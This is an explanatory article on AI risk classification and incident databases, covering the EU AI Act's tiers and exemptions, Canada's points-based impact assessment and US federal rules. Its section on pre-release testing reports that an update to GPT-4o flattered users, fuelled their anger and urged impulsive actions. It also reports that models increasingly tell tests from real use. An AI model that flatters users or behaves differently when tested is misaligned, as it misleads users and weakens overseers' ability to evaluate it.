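# AI risk classification and AI incident databases

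## Classifying systems beforehand and recording failures afterwards

AI risk classification sorts artificial intelligence systems into tiers according to the harm they could do, and each tier carries its own duties. A company that sells a spam filter may have no duties to a regulator, while one that sells software for screening job applicants may have to document it, test it and monitor it after the sale. An AI incident database collects records of events in which AI systems contributed to harm or, in some databases, nearly did. Governments use both, and laws in the European Union and several US states require reports of some of the most serious events.

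A few institutions come up often in this subject. The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, helps carry out the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, drafts definitions that many governments borrow and runs a monitor that gathers press reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that grew out of work its founder began in late 2018 (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

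### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic terms come from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a kitchen knife is a hazard even if it never injures anyone. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The AI Act's definition of risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses almost the same words.

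An AI system can do harm without physically injuring anyone, so AI regulators need a wider definition of harm. The UK's product safety office, OPSS, counts mental, social and economic damage as harm in its 2021 lexicon of risk terms, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an explainer on AI incidents, adds human rights violations.

The ISO/IEC guide also breaks probability into parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a harmful event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hospital uses one AI system to rate how urgently patients need a doctor, and an online shop uses another to recommend products.

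| | Hospital system | Shop's system |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed in a year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of an error for each person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that nobody puts the error right | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| People harmed in a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Severity score for each person harmed | 1,000 | 1 |
| Risk (people harmed × severity) | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The shop's system harms a hundred times more people than the hospital's, but they only end up with a useless purchase that they never return. The hospital's system still carries ten times the risk, because the ten people it harms are urgent patients who wait too long.

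Both results depend on figures that nobody knows well in advance. If the nurses come to trust the hospital system and catch only half of its errors instead of nine in ten, fifty patients wait too long and the risk is five times as great, even though the software has not changed. The severity scores are even less certain because they express a judgment about what matters. Anyone who scored a dangerous delay below 100 would rank the shop's system as riskier.

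Risk is even harder to calculate when rights are involved. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a joint project of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the problem that the word "risk" implies a number, but the AI Act applies it to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgment. There is no agreed way to weigh a wrongful arrest against a late diagnosis. Lawmakers mostly avoid the calculation. The EU, for example, assigns many of its risk tiers by what a system is for.

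### Models and systems, providers and deployers

A risk tier has legal force only if it is clear what it covers and who has to act. An AI model is the trained component, such as a language model, that companies can build into many products. An AI system is a working product or service that uses one or more models. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and in 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for distinguishing models from systems. The model consists of the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. The system adds an interface for inputs and outputs, plus the configuration that connects the parts. A developer's standing instructions to the model therefore belong to the system, and so does a database in which the product looks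 things up. A small set of extra parameters that a company trains and attaches to an existing model belongs to the model. The test is a proposal, but it fits the AI Act's preamble, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

A court has already used the boundary between a model and the app built on it to decide who is responsible for harm. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app only exposed it. The court held them responsible based on what they had added around the model, including their changes to its standing instructions and how they had configured its safety limits. The developers have appealed.

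A regulator can also restrict an AI service when the problem lies in the underlying model. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it found no proper legal basis for the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures and user rights. Sun and colleagues point out that the order applied to the service, although the disputed data had already shaped the model's parameters, and that OpenAI never publicly said whether it had removed or isolated that data.

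The other distinction is between organisations. In the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks), or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. If a company trains a language model, a software firm builds a CV-screening product on it, and a supermarket chain uses that product to shortlist applicants, the company is the model's provider, the software firm is the system's provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The applicants, who would bear any harm, have no role in the scheme. A firm that substantially modifies a system in the Act's high-risk tier takes on the duties of its provider.

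These parties have different duties partly because they know different things. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework that NIST is now revising, notes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not notice that their own use brings risks the developer never considered. In the hospital example, the provider might know the error rate and the hospital might know how many errors its nurses catch, but neither could work out the risk alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how European law tries to bring such knowledge together. A deployer that has to assess a system's effects on personal data relies on information from the system's provider, who in turn has to get some of it from the provider of the model.

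### Why regulators sort in advance

No authority can inspect every AI product, and inspecting most of them would waste time. *Risk levels*, by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), puts the vast majority of AI applications in the group that poses no particular risk, including spam filters, customer service chatbots and computer games. Sorting products by risk lets an authority focus on the rest. OPSS calls this risk-based regulation, in which regulators use the results of risk assessment to set priorities. NIST similarly advises companies that trying to eliminate every risk can backfire, because it draws scarce resources away from the failures that matter most.

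A duty that applies before sale also takes effect while the provider can still redesign the product, before it can cause a death that no later correction could undo. Product safety law ordinarily works this way. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, describes the AI Act as essentially product safety legislation, with stricter requirements for higher risks.

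Acting early means acting on thin evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that move too soon may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Sorting systems into risk tiers is a form of acting early, because the people who define the tiers are predicting which uses will hurt someone, often before many people have used the systems.

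### Why regulators also collect failures

Regulators need incident records because tests before release do not catch every fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on these tests do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

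On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Its tests had missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers had instructions to judge tone and style but none to look for flattery. Some felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a trial had liked it.

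Better tests might have caught the problems in these examples. Researchers did measure the errors of the "warm" models in an experiment, and OpenAI could have told its testers to watch for flattery. But testers have to know what to look for, and that knowledge often comes from a failure. Providers also cannot test everything that customers will do with a general-purpose model. One model may be built into products for hospitals, banks and schools, and a single fault can appear in all of them at once. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists deliberate attacks and unforeseen uses among the sources of failure that assessments before release may not anticipate.

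*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident reporting system as any process that collects information about safety- and rights-related events caused by general-purpose AI. McGregor started the AI Incident Database so that companies could learn from one another's failures. Unlike aviation and nuclear power, the AI industry had no shared record of its failures, and companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. The weakness of this approach is that someone usually has to be hurt, or nearly hurt, before companies can learn anything.

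### What each tool needs from the other

Assigning a system to a risk tier relies on assumptions that incident reports can test. In the worked example, the nurses' success in catching errors was an assumption, and reports of fifty delayed patients where the provider had predicted ten would show that it was wrong. In *AI Incidents*, the OECD expects evidence from incidents to inform risk assessments by documenting what "risky" systems have in common, and to help governments identify high-risk systems and new risks as they appear.

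Incident records can show that a risk tier is too low more easily than they can show that it is too high. A run of serious injuries from systems in a low tier is good evidence that the tier is wrong. An empty record is much weaker evidence, because most incidents may never reach the database. The OECD thinks that incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of the total. A count also means little without the number of people exposed, since fifty delayed patients among 100,000 indicate a far worse system than fifty among a million. A sensible government would not wait for a record of rare, catastrophic harms to accumulate, so it has to classify the systems that could cause them by forecast alone.

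Incident records also need categories. The events McGregor describes include a camera system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and fraudsters who used face-swapping software to get past a bank's identity check. Analysts cannot count or compare these events until an editor has labelled each one by cause, harm or type of system. A fixed set of such labels is called a taxonomy, and its design determines how far analysts can combine records from different countries and years.

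If incident records were labelled with the categories that regulators use for classification, an analyst could compare the harm that lawmakers expected from each kind of system with the harm that followed. Sidhu and colleagues treat the fit between risk categories and incident records as an unsolved problem, because the categories describe what might happen and the records describe what did. Labels also become outdated as technology changes. Under a taxonomy based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Its editors could revise the categories to match current systems, but every revision makes the new records harder to compare with the old ones.

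## Risk tiers defined by use: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Two products that run on the same language model can therefore belong to different risk tiers. The Act bans some uses of AI. Any other system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or if its purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, although some systems with a listed purpose are exempt. The Act sets transparency duties for chatbots and systems that generate content, and hardly any duties for most other systems. General-purpose models fall under separate rules, which depend partly on how much computation went into training them.

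Two documents from 2026 supply much of the detail. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use many examples to explain how the Commission would classify particular systems.

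### The German pyramid

The Act's tiers have a precursor in Germany. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert group appointed by the federal government, proposed five levels of regulation for algorithmic systems and drew them as a pyramid.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special rules |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as transparency duties, a published risk assessment and checks after release |
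| 3 | Regular or significant | Further measures, such as official approval before release |
| 4 | Serious | Further measures, such as a live connection through which a regulator can monitor the system |
| 5 | Untenable | A full or partial ban |

A few months later, the European Commission's white paper on AI cited the five levels but proposed a simpler split between high-risk systems and everything else. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act moved back towards the pyramid, with bans at the top and transparency duties below the high-risk tier.

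The Act kept the pyramid's shape but mostly uses lists of uses to place systems in it. The German plan would have required someone to estimate how much harm each system could do. Regulators also have less to do before release under the Act. The German experts had suggested official approval from the middle of the pyramid upwards, whereas most providers of high-risk systems with a listed use will assess their own products.

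### Prohibited practices

Article 5 of the Act bans practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that leads people into significant harm by manipulating them or exploiting their age, disability or poverty. The Act bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. It also bans predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices. No one may use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may not use live face recognition in public places,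 except in narrow cases such as searching for a missing person. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

Many systems that fall just outside a ban are high-risk. Emotion recognition is the clearest case in the draft guidelines. An employer may not use it on staff in general, but may use it for medical or safety reasons, in which case the system is high-risk. Emotion recognition in a shop or a car is also high-risk. A system that infers emotions from the rhythm of someone's typing counts as emotion recognition, because the European Commission considers that rhythm biometric data, but a system that infers them from the words typed does not. An employer could therefore avoid both the ban and the emotion-recognition entry in the high-risk list by analysing workers' messages instead of their faces to find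 out who is unhappy, although other parts of the Act and data protection law might still apply.

### Safety components of regulated products

Article 6(1) uses existing product safety law to classify some AI systems as high-risk. Annex I lists the relevant EU laws, which cover products such as toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. This approach relies on lawmakers' earlier decisions about which products were dangerous enough to need an independent check.

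The hard part is deciding which software is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council found the 2024 definition too unclear and likely to cover too much, so they narrowed it. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance, automation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. Being part of a regulated product is not enough to qualify either. In a lift, for example, the definition would cover a system that detects a person in the doorway and stops the doors, but not one that sends cabins to the busiest floors.

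The amended Act still covers any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, which limits the effect of the change. For example, AI that adjusts a gas boiler's burner to save fuel is still a safety component if a fault could cause a fire. The manufacturer therefore has to work out what happens when the software fails, much as it would in an ordinary risk assessment.

Two further amendments reduce the number of products under the Act's main requirements. One excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The other moves machinery, including factory robots, to a separate part of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

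### Listed uses

Annex III covers systems that mostly have no product safety law of their own. It names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private services and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. In education, these include deciding admissions, marking students' work and watching for cheating in exams. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

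Small differences in use can determine whether a system is high-risk. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport only verifies identity, so the European Commission leaves it outside the high-risk tier. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it becomes a high-risk identification system. Software that decides who receives unemployment benefit is high-risk, but the Commission does not count a tax remission as a benefit, even where it gives a household the same financial help. According to the Commission's *Essential Services* page, an insurer's system for pricing life insurance is high-risk, while one that decides how much to pay on a health insurance claim is not. These boundaries are fairly easy to apply but harder to defend as a ranking of harm, since a wrongly refused claim can hurt a sick person more than a premium that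 is slightly too high.

Some examples in the draft guidelines are difficult to reconcile. The Act covers credit scoring of "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. The guidelines count sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings, but they also say that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A sole trader is personally liable for the debts of the business, so it is not obvious why the type of data should determine whether the system evaluates a natural person.

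Because providers describe the purpose of their own systems, the European Commission tries to stop them from avoiding the high-risk tier through wording alone. It looks at everything a provider publishes about the product. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use only in the terms of service is not enough. A company could not, for example, forbid recruitment there while its website showed a manager using the product to rank job applicants. Taken literally, this approach would make many general-purpose assistants high-risk unless their providers clearly excluded the listed uses in all their materials.

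Customers can also change a system's tier. A firm that gives an ordinary chatbot a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must normally share documentation and known faults with the firm, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the firm may have to prove the safety of a product whose inner workings it does not know.

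Having a human make the final decision does not by itself remove a system from the high-risk tier. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system. A tool that recommends whom to hire is high-risk even if a manager reads every recommendation. The manager's role matters only as evidence that the tool's task is minor enough for an exemption.

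### Exemptions under Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does no more than one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group that each child is applying for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as marks that are out of line with a teacher's earlier marking. It may not replace or influence the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
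- It performs a preparatory task, such as giving an official general references to the law that applies.

These exemptions do not cover safety components of products. Lawmakers created them on the grounds that such systems do not materially influence decisions about people. Under the draft guidelines, for example, software for visa files can scan documents, turn them into text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates and still keep the exemption. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", hides some of them or suggests what the official should do next.

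Providers cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into harmless-looking pieces. The European Commission treats components that together influence a decision about a person as a single system, and does the same for AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A component remains eligible for an exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence the case.

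Once a system meets one of the four conditions for exemption, the draft guidelines require no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk. This spares small providers an expensive analysis and makes the results more predictable. But a narrow task is not necessarily safe, because an unnoticed error in a minor step can decide a case. To address this, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly and in light of the rule that the system must not materially influence the outcome. This helps, but brings back some of the uncertainty that the four conditions were supposed to remove.

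A system that profiles people cannot be exempted from the high-risk category. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions could qualify for an exemption because it detects patterns. But if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk, even if it does not profile the applicants. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because the system may draw no conclusion about them.

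The profiling rule applies only to systems with a listed use. Profiling customers to recommend shoes does not make an online shop's system high-risk. The Commission likewise does not count a bank's system for personalised marketing as high-risk, as long as its classifications play no part in judging creditworthiness.

No authority approves an exemption in advance. The provider writes down the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. It must then register the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. The European Parliament and Council kept it because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or a list of the countries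 where the system is available. The public can still see which exemption the provider claimed, but only an authority can demand the full reasoning.

### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 of the Act requires providers and deployers to disclose certain uses of AI. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also ensure that AI-generated text, images, audio and video are marked in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is used on them. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk requirements, so a recruitment chatbot that screens candidates has to meet both.

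The Act sets no tier-specific duties for systems outside these groups, but their providers must still follow other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. All providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus weakened this duty, they had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge.

### What a high-risk provider must do, and who checks

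The provider of a high-risk system has duties before and after sale. Under the Act, it must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable data for training and testing, and examine them for bias
- keep technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs events automatically
- give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits
- design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it
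- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system, which sets out who in the company is responsible for what
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies and attach the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU law
- register the system in the EU database if it has a listed use, with some exceptions
- monitor the system after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents

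A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. For most listed uses, the provider carries it out alone. Among these uses, only biometric systems may need an outside body. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the law on that product already requires. How much independent scrutiny a system gets before sale therefore depends on why it is classed as high-risk. For example, a pacemaker containing AI needs an outside assessor, but the provider of a system that decides who gets social housing can assess it alone.

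National market surveillance authorities check systems after they reach the market. They can demand documents, re-examine a provider's classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that called its system low-risk to avoid the requirements. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, according to the summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

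The AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises some AI systems. It has sole responsibility for a system when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and regulated products. If a public body buys a chatbot directly from the company that trained the underlying model, the AI Office supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the public body as deployer.

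### Three tools in one welfare office

Suppose a welfare office wants to process claims for housing benefit faster and considers three tools.

One tool scores applicants' eligibility for housing assistance, using their income, household size, work history and record of paying bills. The provider first has to rule out prohibited social scoring, which the tool could be doing if it penalised people for behaviour unrelated to housing. The tool is not part of a regulated product, but its use is listed in Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. It cannot be exempted, because it judges individual cases and profiles the applicants. It is therefore high-risk, even though an official makes the final decision.

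The tool's provider must meet all the duties listed above, and it assesses its own compliance. Before using the tool, the office must assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool and assign competent staff to oversee it. If the resulting decision seriously affects an applicant, they can ask the office to explain the tool's role in it.

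The office also considers software that only turns scanned application forms into text. The draft guidelines do not discuss this product, but they exempt the visa software that does the same job and a tool that translates benefit applications. In the Commission's view, translation falls within the listed use but does not decide whether anyone is eligible. The form reader would very likely qualify for the exemption on the same grounds. Its provider would have to document the exemption and register the product but would avoid the high-risk duties.

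Even this simple tool can do harm. If it misreads a monthly income of €1,100 as €7,100, the office may reject a family that qualifies. The exemption makes sense only if an official compares the text with the form, or at least notices that the figure looks wrong. The tool would remain exempt if it also flagged forms with missing answers so that the office could return them. If it flagged signs of fraud, it would be high-risk, because the European Commission considers that such a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal even when an official investigates. If the provider sold the form reader and the scoring tool as one package, with the extracted text used directly in the score, the whole package would be high-risk.

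The third product is a chatbot that answers questions. The same language model could power three versions of it, and the tier of each depends on who asks the questions and what they are about. If members of the public use the chatbot to find opening hours or the right form, that use is not listed. The provider avoids the high-risk duties but must still tell people that they are talking to a machine and mark the chatbot's text in a form that software can detect. If officials use it to look up facts in an application, such as the applicant's age, that use is listed but can be exempt as long as the official reviews the information. If an official describes a particular applicant and the chatbot gives legal answers about that person's eligibility, it is high-risk.

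A version of the chatbot that tells people whether they are likely to qualify is harder to classify, and none of the draft's examples on benefits covers it. In the section on credit, the Commission excludes from the high-risk category a tool that shows loan applicants how their answers might affect their chances, because the tool plays no part in the lender's formal assessment. A provider could argue that the same reasoning applies to a benefits chatbot. But someone wrongly told that they do not qualify may never apply, so no formal assessment would correct the mistake. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility, and this wording seems to support treating the chatbot as high-risk. A provider could avoid the question by limiting the chatbot to general information.

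### The status of the guidelines and the new dates

The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, six months before the rules for listed uses were supposed to apply. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. It consulted on the draft until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. That version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. Market surveillance authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need good reasons.

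The late guidelines helped delay the law by playing a key role in speeding the Omnibus through, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The European Parliament and Council also cited missing technical standards and countries that had not yet set up their authorities.

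| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices in the 2024 Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems with listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
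| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date in the last two rows is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy before that date can keep selling identical copies. This spares companies from rebuilding existing products, but it also gives them an incentive to release products early and leave them unchanged.

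Public authorities get a fixed deadline instead of an open-ended exception. If the welfare office installs its scoring tool before December 2027 and the provider does not significantly change the design, the office and the provider have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

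## Other ways of drawing risk tiers

The EU places most AI systems in a tier by looking up their intended purpose in a list. Canada adds up points from a questionnaire. US federal agencies ask how heavily a decision relies on an AI system's output and how that decision affects people. For general-purpose models, the EU and some US states measure the computation used in training, while developers test what their own models can do.

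These methods pick out different systems. The welfare office's scoring tool matters a great deal under the Canadian and US federal rules, but its developer could probably train it on a laptop, so it would fall below any compute threshold. A large language model can cross a compute threshold before anyone has decided what to use it for.

### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees management rules for the federal government, wrote the questions. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the current scoring, in which 65 questions add risk points and 41 add mitigation points.

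| Group of questions | Number | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System: what it does, who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: whether anyone can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision: the area of government it belongs to | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: effects on rights, health, income and so on | 20 | 52 |
| Data: personal information, sources, security | 16 | 55 |
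| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Measures that reduce risk: data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department first adds up the raw impact score. If it has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

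The levels matter because a separate policy attaches duties to them. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that this policy was last amended in June 2025. In the table below, the score bands come from the current tool, and the peer-review duties come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, so the final duties may differ.

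| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with independent reports |
| Final decision (draft) | System may decide | System may decide | A human | A human |
| Explanation (draft) | General, published | Also individual, for refusals | Also individual, for refusals | Also individual, for refusals |
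| Approval (draft) | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which predates the draft, already required a human decision and the approvals at levels III and IV.

Suppose a Canadian federal department wanted to use the housing-benefit scoring tool. The maximum points are real, but the tool's points are invented.

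| Group | Tool's points | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 of 22 | Serves disadvantaged groups and attracts public scrutiny |
| System | 8 of 17 | An outside company built it |
| Algorithm | 8 of 15 | It learned patterns from data that are hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 of 8 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 33 of 52 | A wrong refusal could cost a family its home |
| Data | 30 of 55 | Personal information from several sources |
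| **Total** | **92 of 169** | |

The raw score is 54% of the maximum, which puts the tool at level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, the tool stays at level III and an official has to make every final decision. With one more point, the score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and the tool drops to level II. Under the draft duties, the tool could then refuse housing benefit without an official deciding the case. The department might earn the extra point just by publishing a document about data quality.

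Carrying out the duties at a given level does not lower the level. Only a new assessment can change it. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they publish the final result. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

A points system can account for many features that a list of uses ignores, such as whether a decision is reversible. It also makes departments publish their reasoning. But some of the weights are odd, because the data questions carry more points than the impact questions. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would reach only 31%, which is level II. Real systems always score some points elsewhere, but one that severely harms the people it judges could still get a moderate total.

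The bigger weakness is that departments score themselves. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* illustrates this. The department wanted to use machine learning on a backlog of unemployment benefit claims that needed recalculating because of new information. About 300,000 such cases arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the cases where it predicts no change and officers can concentrate on the rest.

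Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the department gave this system 30 points, which made it level I. Eighteen came from questions about data. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high and that the system would have little or no effect on people's economic interests. Yet these clients had claimed unemployment benefit, and the department described the worst case as closing the claim of someone who was owed more money.

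It reported that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". If that means one in ten of the closed claims should have changed, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 errors, some of them underpayments. The department planned random manual checks. Officers would also recalculate a claim if the client asked, but clients who do not know they are underpaid have little reason to ask.

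Several of the written justifications do not help readers judge the scores. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer two separate questions, one on why the effects on rights would be small and one on why the effects on dignity and privacy would be. It also answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations.

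An outside reviewer might have challenged these answers. Under the peer-review guide, reviewers should check the assigned level first and, if they find discrepancies, pause until the department has addressed them. But level I systems do not need a review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at level I can avoid the review that might have caught the mistake.

The questionnaire has since become more detailed. Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about the impact on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is close to the error that the employment department described. But a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer when the department knows less about it. The team that maintains the questionnaire called it a work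 in progress, according to World Privacy Forum (2024).

### How much a decision relies on AI

The US federal government uses a single test instead of a score. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum applies primarily to government rather than to private companies, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

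Under the definition quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, an agency's use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system that schedules the cleaning of an agency's offices does not qualify because its decisions have no such effect. A system that corrects the spelling in an official's letter refusing a benefit does not qualify either, because although the refusal is serious, the AI's output is not a principal basis for it.

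The memo replaced two categories from the Biden administration, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, with the single category of "high-impact" AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An appendix lists examples of high-impact uses, including some in critical infrastructure, but the list is not exhaustive, so an unlisted use can still be high-impact.

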